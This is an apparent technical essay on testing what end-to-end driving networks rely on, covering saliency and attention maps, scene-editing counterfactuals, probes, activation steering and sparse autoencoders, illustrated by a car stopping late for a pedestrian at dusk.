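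Kim and Canny grouped the bright parts of each attention map into clusters, blacked out one cluster at a time in the input image, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they removed the cluster from the map. They removed 62% of the clusters in a set of recordings from the company Comma.ai, and 58% in another set, mostly of highway driving.

More than half of what the network attended to made no measurable difference. Kim and Canny suggest, reasonably, that attention has to pick out everything that might matter, and later layers determine what does. Their network, for example, attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. They also found that adding attention barely changed accuracy. On the Comma.ai recordings, the average steering error was 2.54 degrees without attention and 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with it, depending on a training setting.

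The share of discarded clusters could be too high because the researchers blacked out one cluster at a time. Policy A brakes for either a pedestrian or a brake light, so the test would discard both whenever both are present. The share could also be too low, since a black patch on the road is unusual and might change the steering regardless of what it covers.

### Randomised weights and labels

A map can look convincing even when it depends little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with two tests on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

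Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however much they destroyed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backpropagation is popular partly because its maps are crisp, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that such methods did well on other measures of quality.

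In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them. It reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the image, as if the network had recognised it.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple image filter that traces outlines without a trained network, and find that it produces very similar pictures. A sharp outline of the pedestrian at dusk could therefore be little more than a tracing of the camera image.

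After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the Integrated Gradients map, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones. Someone comparing the maps by eye might therefore have missed the change. *TuringPAI* (2026) makes a similar visual comparison, using Integrated Gradients on two versions of a driving VLA during left turns. It points to a vulnerable road user who stands out more clearly in one version's maps, and rightly presents this as a qualitative difference that may indicate an additional cue.

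Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images skewed the results of the randomisation tests. If a photograph contains a single object in the middle, a map for a trained network should highlight that object. A map for an untrained network may well highlight it too, because even random filters respond to an object on a plain background. The two maps would then be similar even if the method had no fault.

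To test this, they built tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the weight test on these tasks.

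Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method whose maps do not depend on the network, but they argue that the test is too weak to rank the methods that pass it. I think an assessor can still make limited use of the test, and that it suits street scenes, which contain many objects, better than photographs of one bird. She can ask the developer to draw the same maps for a copy of the driving network with random weights. If she can't tell the two sets apart, she can disregard the maps. If they look different, she has learned only that the maps depend on the network somehow.

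### Claims about game-playing agents

A method can pass the randomisation tests and still mislead people who draw conclusions from its maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used heat maps to explain agents that had learned to play video games. Like driving policies, these agents turn images into a sequence of actions. The survey covered 90 papers and found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the bright area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

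They then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can reach the top rows. Heat maps of trained agents are bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at it. If they have, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves.

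Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them change its state directly, so that every altered image was one the game could produce. In one test they shifted the bricks sideways, and in another they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The brightness did not consistently follow the tunnel, so the presence of a tunnel alone could not explain why that region was bright in the original frame.

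The experiment compares one map with another, so it leaves open whether the agent has no concept of a tunnel or the maps fail to show that concept. Either way, the original inference fails. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the scene.

### Deletion and insertion tests on current planners

Engineers often test maps for current planners by deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, they blank out regions of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the output departs from the original. In an insertion test, they start with a blank image and restore the regions in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output changes early in the deletion test and recovers early in the insertion test. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

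In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests to three end-to-end planners that use six cameras. Planners output a path rather than a classifier's confidence score, so the researchers measured how far the path moved when the images were altered. They compared three ways of ranking image regions on 1,000 recorded scenes. RISE covers random parts of the images and averages the effects. EAGLE searches step by step for the region that adds most to the explanation. Their own coarse-to-fine method saves time by searching groups of regions first.

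| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
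| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

All three methods used the same regions and blanked them out in the same way, so their scores differ because they ranked the regions differently. An assessor could therefore get noticeably different maps of the same decision depending on the method the developer chose. However, RISE scored low partly because the tests favor the coarse-to-fine method, which picks regions by how well they preserve the path when kept and how much they disturb it when removed. This is nearly what the tests measure.

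*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion don't check whether the network processes the altered image in the same way as the original. Suppose a car is driving straight ahead and the engineer has blanked out most of the street. The planner might fall back on the car's current speed and direction and plan the same straight path. A heat map that highlighted the few visible regions would then score well, even though the decision didn't depend on them.

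Yang and colleagues also found a use for the maps that doesn't require anyone to interpret them. They calculated how concentrated each map was overall, within each camera and across cameras, on the theory that a planner relying on a small part of its view is more fragile. They used these figures to predict whether the planned path would run into an obstacle's recorded position. Given one scene with such a collision and one without, their method ranked the collision scene as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on simple facts about the objects in the scene, such as how many were visible, scored 55% to 64%.

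This could help an assessor choose which recordings to examine. It takes 3 to 21 minutes per scene, which is far too slow to warn a driver. The scenes were recordings, so nobody knows whether the planners would have caused a crash.

### Does attention reveal what current planners use?

Recent experiments on attention have produced mixed results. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that reads a grid of image features from three cameras. When they replaced the 5% of cells that received the most attention with the average cell from the same camera, the planned path moved by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved it by 0.066 metres, and replacing the 5% with the least attention moved it by less than a millimetre.

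In this planner, attention is a good guide to which cells matter. The evidence is stronger than PilotNet's in that it includes a comparison with random cells, but it comes from only 12 scenes. A cell's features also come partly from the last layer of a language model, which has already mixed information from elsewhere in the images and the prompt, so a cell doesn't represent just one patch of the image. The cell over the pedestrian may matter because of information from somewhere else.

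*Discrete-WAM* shows the opposite pattern. Its attention maps are bright on roads, lane markings and vehicles, but also on the sky. Masking the top third of the front image, where the sky usually is, raised the planned path's average error relative to the human driver's path only from 0.770 to 0.772 metres. The paper suggests that the sky serves partly as an attention sink. Attention weights have to add up to 1, and a smooth, unchanging region is a convenient place for weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

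In the same experiment, the researchers kept only the top third of the front image, removing the road, and the error was still just 0.780 metres. A difference of one centimetre is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the lower part of the image is essential for accurate planning. The network also receives the car's own motion and a navigation command, and it may rely on these in most scenes, a weakness that Guan and colleagues describe in jointly trained planners. An average error can also hide large changes in a few scenes. Attention maps that highlighted lane markings did not indicate that the network could do almost as well without seeing them in the front camera.

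In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) raised the attention scores in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* for image patches that showed other road users, using 50 synthetic lane-change scenes. The more they raised the scores, the further the planned path moved. Raising them in the first eight layers moved the path by 2 centimetres, and raising them in all 36 moved it by 67.6 centimetres.

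So attention does affect the path in this VLA, but the path tended to shift towards the road user who received more attention. This gives assessors a reason not to assume that a bright patch over a pedestrian means the car is taking care to avoid her.

Many papers still present attention as an explanation without testing whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) describes its planner as transparent and supports its attention mechanism by showing that the success rate falls from 95% to 92% without it. This is evidence that the mechanism helps the car drive, but not that it explains the car's decisions. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues,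 2026) scores its model by whether the model's action and stated reason both match human labels, which measures how plausible the reasons are, not how faithful.

### Reading a map of the late stop

Suppose the developer gives the assessor a map of the late stop in which the brake lights ahead are bright and the pedestrian is dark. This is a useful lead because it suggests that the policy may have waited for the car in front. The assessor can then ask for scenes that contain only the car or only the pedestrian.

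Maps are also an easy way to notice gross errors. If all the recordings from one city had a watermark in the corner of the image, a policy might learn to drive more slowly whenever the watermark appeared. A bright corner in map after map would make this obvious to anyone, and masking the corner would confirm it in minutes.

A pedestrian who appears dark on a heat map is only weak evidence that the policy ignored her. Suppose a policy brakes at full strength for anyone within ten metres. When she is five metres away, a slight change to her pixels doesn't affect the braking, so a gradient map leaves her dark even though she is the only reason the car is stopping. A transformer's attention map can also leave her dark, because information about her may have moved to another patch before the layer shown. To establish that the policy ignored her, the assessor needs someone to remove her from the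 image and run the network again.

Each map describes a single frame, so a pedestrian highlighted in one frame doesn't establish how the policy will treat the next pedestrian. In Breakout, moving the bricks sideways changed how brightly the map highlighted the tunnel, even though the game is much simpler than driving, with only a handful of objects and no weather.

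## Experiments that change the scene and watch the decision

To find out whether the pedestrian made the car brake at dusk, an engineer can take the recorded images, remove the pedestrian, leave everything else alone and run the same network again. If f is the driving policy, x the recording, x′ the edited copy and ε the path generator's random noise, if it uses any, the effect of the edit is

f(x, ε) − f(x′, ε)

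The weights, the noise and the rest of the scene are the same in both runs, so any difference between the outputs must come from the edit. A heat map alone doesn't support such a claim, because gradients and attention weights don't show what the network would do without the pedestrian. For the same reason, the engineers who made heat maps for PilotNet then shifted the highlighted objects.

One edit is seldom enough. The pedestrian stepped out at about the moment the car ahead braked, so the engineer needs four versions of the scene: with both the pedestrian and the brake lights, with only the pedestrian, with only the brake lights, and with neither. She should also use the same software to make an edit that should not affect the braking, such as removing a litter bin. If the braking also changes after that edit, the policy may be reacting to traces the editing left in the image.

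### Braking because the car is already braking

Such tests are useful in imitation learning because a network can learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's input includes the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B's input includes only the windscreen view. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

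A hypothetical example shows how training can miss this. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes twice, for 30 frames each time, and the light shows whether she was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong each time she starts or stops braking, which makes four errors. A policy that followed it would be 99.6% accurate on the recording but would never brake on the road, because the light would not come on until the car had already braked.

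The light and the braking occur together because both depend on what the driver did a moment before. Switching the light on by hand would not change what the driver does. A test on held-out recordings won't reveal that the light doesn't cause the braking, because the two occur together there as well.

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simpler tasks: a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged simulated robot (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition the network could also see the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the other, this information was missing or replaced with noise. The network design and the demonstrations were the same in both.

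All the networks matched held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The networks that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the network that didn't, but it played worse.

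For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. Wang's group trained one policy with the car's past positions as an input and one without:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

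The policy that performed better on recordings drove worse, which fits the theory. However, the spreads for interventions and collisions overlap, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history the policy relied on.

The proposed remedy is also a series of interventions. The researchers trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, let it act with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. It requires inputs already separated into meaningful quantities, which camera pixels are not, and had not yet been tried on realistic driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) makes a similar criticism of the experiments, in which the misleading input was added on purpose. It focuses on the most common natural case,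 a policy that sees several past frames and learns to repeat its last action.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the fact that an engineer can usually choose a run's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert. They too demonstrate it only on two small control tasks.

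A policy that repeats its last action will tend to brake late, because its braking depends on signs that braking has already begun. To test for this in the late stop, an engineer could keep the images fixed and change the recorded speed and past motion that the policy receives.

### Planners that hardly used their cameras

Researchers have run this kind of test on well-known end-to-end planners. For years, these planners were compared on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The main score was the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

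In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that used no camera or laser scanner data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, a planner that used six cameras as well as the car's own motion. The network's collision rate was higher, at 0.19% compared with 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

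Adding the command cut the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres, but this was more help than it should have given, because the command contained a hint about the path the network had to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. They call their network a toy that could not drive, and they used it to criticise the benchmark. Most of the recorded driving is roughly straight, and a car going straight at a steady speed will usually be doing the same three seconds later.

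Two planners can reach the same score in different ways, so a blind network's good score doesn't prove that planners with cameras ignore the images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested VAD-Base directly by changing either the images or the speed it received and running it again without retraining.

| Change to the input | Path error (metres) | Collisions (%) | Path crosses the road edge (%) |
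|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank cameras, the planner's object detection scored zero, but the path error rose by only nine centimetres. An assessor who saw a detected pedestrian in this planner's log would therefore have had little reason to think the detection affected the plan.

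With the speed set to zero, the planner produced an almost stationary path, with an average error of 6.16 metres. Halving the speed led to about half that error. Multiplying the stated speed by the time would give roughly the same results. Some sensitivity to speed is reasonable, because a slower car covers less ground, but the images were intact in these runs and did little to correct the false speed.

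Blanking the cameras left the path error largely unaffected, but collisions rose by more than half and the path crossed the edge of the road 50% more often. Li and colleagues' claim that planning as a whole was largely unaffected is therefore too strong. The number of extra collisions is small (about ten in a test set of this size), but the cameras seem to have mattered in just those few scenes where it was dangerous to carry on as before, which an average over mostly straight roads does not show.

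The last column shows a measure that Li and colleagues introduced because the usual scores did not penalise leaving the road. It changed the assessment of another planner, UniAD, whose final step adjusts the path to avoid other road users. That step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new measure also has a weakness, because the stationary paths in the bottom row of the table got the best score.

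### After nuScenes

In a closed-loop test, a policy can't rely on a human driver's motion, because the speed and past positions it receives result from its own decisions. A policy that only continues its current motion will eventually hit something. Later work has moved toward such tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), for example, adopts the road-edge measure on nuScenes and adds test drives in the CARLA simulator. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary, since they cannot measure how errors build up or whether the policy can recover from them.

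Researchers have also changed what they score. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that separately scores collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. On its combined score, UniAD gets 83.4, the paper's own planner 92.6 and the human driver 94.8.

Better benchmarks make it harder to score well with a bad shortcut, but they don't identify what a planner responds to. For example, a policy that brakes for the brake lights ahead will pass any test in which the car in front brakes for a pedestrian first. Unlike recordings, closed-loop simulators also rely on simulated images and road users. Li and colleagues point out that these differ from real ones, so a failure in the simulator may not occur on the street, and a failure on the street may not occur in the simulator.

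### Searching for the smallest change

All these tests require someone to guess which input matters. Counterfactual explanation methods instead use an algorithm to search for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's decision.

Searching for a counterfactual by adjusting pixels directly fails because the algorithm finds a faint pattern, invisible to people, that flips the decision. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of the change. A method for producing counterfactuals therefore has to search only among changes that mean something to a person.

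Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, do this with an image generator:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel of the scene as road, car, traffic light, building and so on. This layout, S, stays fixed.
2. An encoder summarises the appearance of each class in a list of numbers, z_c. Together these codes form z.
3. An optimisation procedure adjusts z to minimise L(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖². Here G is the generator, M the network under examination, y the opposite decision and z_c⁰ the original codes. The first term is large while M still makes its old decision, and the second grows as the appearance departs from the original.
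4. The generator turns the final codes into an image, which a person can compare with the original.

Jacob and colleagues examined a network that looks at a single image and decides between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". They searched for changes to the image that would flip the decision. The search usually changed the colour of traffic lights or the brake lights of the car ahead, both of which should affect the decision. A user can also restrict the search to one class of object. In one scene with a red light and a stopped car in the way, changing only the traffic light flipped the decision to "move forward". Green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings could also flip the network's decision.

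*OCTET*, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), can also move, add and remove objects. Its generator represents the scene as up to 40 blobs, each with a position, size, shape and angle, plus a separate code for its appearance. The procedure first adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the original image and then searches for a change that flips the decision. The search penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours altering a few blobs over altering all of them slightly.

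Most of the experiments again examined a classifier, trained to judge whether a car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The distance to the car ahead and its brake lights both affected the decisions to go forward and to stop. In one scene the network did not decide to stop, although the brake lights of the car ahead appeared to be on. It would have decided to stop if that car had been closer with brighter lights, but also if some other vehicle had shown brake lights. The researchers found this unexpected and thought it might call for further investigation. They also applied the method to a network that marks the drivable parts of an image. That network counted a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

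Zemni and colleagues also tested whether people can find a fault this way. They trained a classifier with a planted flaw, so that cars on the left affected its decision about turning right. Twenty people saw examples with counterfactual images, and twenty saw the same examples without them. Afterwards, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side when describing how the network worked, and nobody in the second group did. The first group also predicted the network's decisions on new images more accurately, with 70% correct against 52.5%. The second group saw no altered images, so the study doesn't show whether the search works better than a few edits an engineer picks by hand.

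These results may not carry over to a car. A classifier's decision changes when its label changes, but a planner outputs a path, so somebody has to decide how much the path must change to count as a different decision. *STEEX* produced an image that flipped the decision in more than 99.5% of cases. An assessor could expect such an image for almost any decision, so finding one means little in itself. The gleams on buildings might reveal a real weakness in the network, or the generator might have added a texture that flips the decision but that no real reflection would have. Testing the network on photographs of real reflections could show which explanation is right.

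The rest of the scene can also change slightly, because the generator has to redraw the whole image. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge small differences in regions that the search was not supposed to touch. To isolate the effect of the edit, the engineer should compare the network's decisions on the edited image and on an unedited image passed through the same generator. Zemni and colleagues partly deal with these unintended changes by making the reconstruction preserve the features that the network uses.

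### Editing recorded drives

Current image editors can insert a pedestrian into a photograph on request, so engineers no longer need a special generator. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes an automatic way to make such edits. A detector lists the objects in the front camera's image, and a vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed list: changing a traffic light's colour, adding or removing a light, pedestrian or stop sign, or moving a stop sign. The software rejects any proposal that isn't on the list, and an image editor makes the permitted edits. The researchers use each pair of original and edited images to see which features inside a driving network respond to the change.

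Such a list suits an assessor because she can finalize it before seeing any results. But the procedure skips every scene for which the language model finds no suitable edit, so the remaining scenes are not a random sample of driving. If the planner uses several cameras or past frames, the edited images must also show the same pedestrian in all of them, at the right size and moving at a believable speed.

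*SparseWAM* tests its planner on driving scenes edited to remove the lead car, insert pedestrians, or change the weather or lighting. It reports that the planner's internal summary of the scene, 16 short codes per frame, responded strongly to edits that should change the driving and much less to changes in weather and light. For the late stop, such a result would be encouraging but incomplete, because a change in the internal summary doesn't guarantee a change in the path, and rain and darkness are sometimes good reasons to drive differently. Someone also has to check the edited images, since a pedestrian test is invalid if the software failed to add the pedestrian.

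World models, which are networks that generate video of what the car would see if it followed a given plan, could allow a fuller test. In principle, an engineer could replay the dusk scene with earlier braking and watch the encounter to its end. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists many developers who claim this ability, including Waymo, which has simulated a recorded drive along a different route.

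*Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. The researchers asked world models for video of a car driving at half speed and compared the distances in it with real measurements. In video from the model Epona, the camera travelled roughly as far as the plan required (1.18 times the planned length), but the distance to the scene ahead changed only about a quarter as much as in real video, as if the street were moving along with the car. If the gap to the pedestrian should have closed by eight metres, such a video would close it by about two. Even if the video looked convincing, an assessor could not use it to judge whether earlier braking would have left enough room.

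### Which edits, on which scenes, and with whose software

Even a perfectly realistic edit can mislead if it is the only one reported. Policy B brakes only when it detects both a pedestrian and a brake light, so either removing the pedestrian or switching off the light stops it from braking. A developer who shows only the first edit can truthfully say that the car would not have braked without the pedestrian, without revealing that the brake light was also necessary. Policy A brakes for either one, so it keeps braking after each edit alone, and a search must make both edits together to find a change that stops it. The developer should therefore report every edit tried, including those that did not change the decision.

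The choice of scenes limits the result in the same way. If a policy brakes for a lone pedestrian in all of 300 edited scenes, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such scenes, but only if the 300 are a random sample of the scenes she cares about, rather than scenes that happened to be easy to edit. But if the policy fails in even one realistic scene, she knows that the failure is possible and can ask for more scenes like it.

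For these experiments, an engineer must be able to run the exact software version of the policy, supply the earlier frames and the speed and navigation inputs, and control the noise. *STEEX* and *OCTET* also require the network's weights, because their search works backwards through the network. An assessor who has only the car can still change the physical scene. She can put a dummy pedestrian on a test track at dusk and repeat the run with and without a braking car in front. This tests the whole vehicle, including any separate emergency brake, with real light and real cameras.

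## Experiments on concepts inside the network and on simplified models of it

Removing the pedestrian from the dusk recording can show whether she affected the braking, but not where in the network the one-second delay arose. The network may have failed to detect her at first, or it may have detected her immediately without changing the planned path. The first fault calls for better cameras or more training images of people in poor light, while the second calls for changes to how the network plans. To tell which fault occurred, an engineer has to examine the numbers that the network computes between receiving the image and producing the path.

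### Reading out a concept

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, h, called its activations or hidden state. The simplest probe, a linear one, computes w · h + b, with w and b fitted so that the result is positive when, for example, a pedestrian is present and negative otherwise. If the probe classifies new scenes correctly, h contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

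Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used the CARLA simulator to build scenes identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian stood ahead. They ran the images through six small models that answer questions about pictures, one of them adapted to driving. The pedestrian stood 5 to 50 metres away. The test images came from a town not used to fit the probes.

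Probes could detect the pedestrian's presence from the middle of the image-processing layers through the last layer. None of the models encoded her walking direction in this explicit form, though at short distances a probe could sometimes recover it from the layout of the image. All the concepts became harder to detect as the distance grew.

The researchers also asked each model questions such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" Sometimes a model answered wrongly even though a probe could read the right answer from its activations. They call this a cognitive failure, and a perceptual failure if the probe can't read the answer either. An engineer could make the same distinction for the late stop by running a pedestrian probe on every frame. If the probe detects the pedestrian a second late, perception is the first thing to check, but if it detects her immediately, the delay probably arose after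 perception.

A successful probe doesn't show that the planner uses the information, and a failed probe is only weak evidence that the network lacks it. The network may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the researchers may have lost it when preparing the data. Theodoridis and colleagues, for example, averaged the activations over large parts of the image to save storage, which may have removed information the network held.

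### Steering

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers can change the activations and see what happens to the output. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, did this with three networks that forecast where road users will go next. These networks take past movements, a map and traffic-light states instead of camera images. The procedure for speed was:

1. Sort recorded movements into classes, such as low and high speed, and check with a probe that the hidden states separate them.
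2. Pair slow examples with fast ones and subtract their hidden states.
3. Find the single direction, v, that best captures these differences. This is the control vector.
4. Run the network with h + τv in place of h, where τ sets the strength of the push, and record how the forecast changes.

For one network, RedMotion, the probe identified the speed class correctly in 94.5% of cases on a Waymo dataset, and the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ (R² = 0.969). On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the probe was correct in 75.3% of cases, and the relationship between τ and forecast speed was much weaker (R² = 0.275). When the researchers refined the control vector with a sparse autoencoder, a setting of −50 slowed the forecast movement by roughly 50%.

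They also altered the Waymo recordings so that traffic moved at half its real speed during the period the network had to forecast. Applying the push of −50 reduced the average error of the network's best forecast from 3.27 metres to 1.17 metres. Because they already knew how much slower the traffic was, this shows that the control works but doesn't show that the network can detect such a change.

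Steering is an intervention, but it may not isolate the concept the control vector is named after. Taş and Wagner's direction from slow to fast lies only 10.9 degrees from their direction from pedestrian to vehicle (cosine 0.98), so a push along one is almost the same as a push along the other. They expected this, since vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. If an engineer pushed a planner's activations towards "pedestrian" and the car slowed down, she could not be sure whether it had responded to a person or to slow movement in general.

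Pushing the hidden state strongly along a concept's direction can produce activations that never occur in normal driving. The planner's response then shows that the direction can affect its output, but not that the planner relies on it on the road. Activation patching stays closer to normal operation. The engineer copies part of the hidden state from a run with a pedestrian into a run without one, and checks whether the car brakes.

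Because patching every part of a large network takes many runs, researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with actual patching results in robot-control models. The two matched closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, especially in π0.5's early layers. In GR00T, instructions about direction had large estimated effects on the robot's actions but changed the internal representation very little, so a small change in the representation may still be important.

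### Sparse autoencoders in a planner

Probes find only the concepts somebody thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It approximates the hidden state as Dz, where D is a learned dictionary of directions and z measures how strongly each one is present. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder with 256 features into GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. At most 64 features could be active for any path. To name a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most.

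GTRS has a separate score for each requirement, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The researchers replaced individual features with their average values and measured how each score changed. Replacing features that responded to a car ahead changed the traffic-light score. The researchers' explanation is that the recordings often show a junction or a red light when a car is close in front, so the planner has learned to use the car as a sign of one. This resembles the policy that brakes for brake lights instead of the pedestrian, but the researchers didn't need to suspect the problem beforehand to find it.

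The study also gives examples of information that is present but has little or unexpected influence. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active although the planner went straight, and the feature counted against the chosen path. In a second planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, which would matter to an assessor who had treated that camera as a source of safety.

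Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that strongly influenced the scores. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the combined driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner became more cautious. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The researchers chose the features for their influence, not because they had identified a mistaken concept in them, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone understood what the features represented.

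The planner scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, so inserting it had lowered the score by almost three points out of a hundred, even though it reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the hidden states. A larger autoencoder that reproduced 99.2% raised the score to 0.552. The small part of the variance that is lost evidently affects the driving, and the planner the researchers analysed is not quite the one they started with. A feature that matters only when someone steps off the kerb at dusk would add very little to the variance, so an autoencoder could omit it and still have a good average reconstruction.

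### Building the concepts in

Developers can also design a network around concepts people have chosen. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the result from those concepts. A driving version might compute a number each for "pedestrian on the road", "lead car braking" and "light is red", and decide whether to brake from these three numbers alone. The assessor could correct a wrong number by hand and see whether the decision changed.

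Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a component can predict a concept well and still encode other information. Suppose the pedestrian number is 0.90 when the lead car is braking and 0.85 when it isn't. Both values mean "pedestrian", but the next layer could use the difference to respond to the brake lights. Setting the number to zero would then remove both pieces of information, and the assessor would attribute the whole effect to the pedestrian when the car's braking caused part of it. Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty that discourages components from encoding this extra information.

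A strict bottleneck has the opposite problem, because the network can't use anything the developer left off the list of concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that accuracy may fall when a task depends strongly on missing concepts. Driving also depends on timing, and a concept such as "pedestrian on the road" doesn't show whether the pedestrian is walking into the car's path or away from it. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) criticises models with fixed concepts for failing to represent how a scene develops over time.

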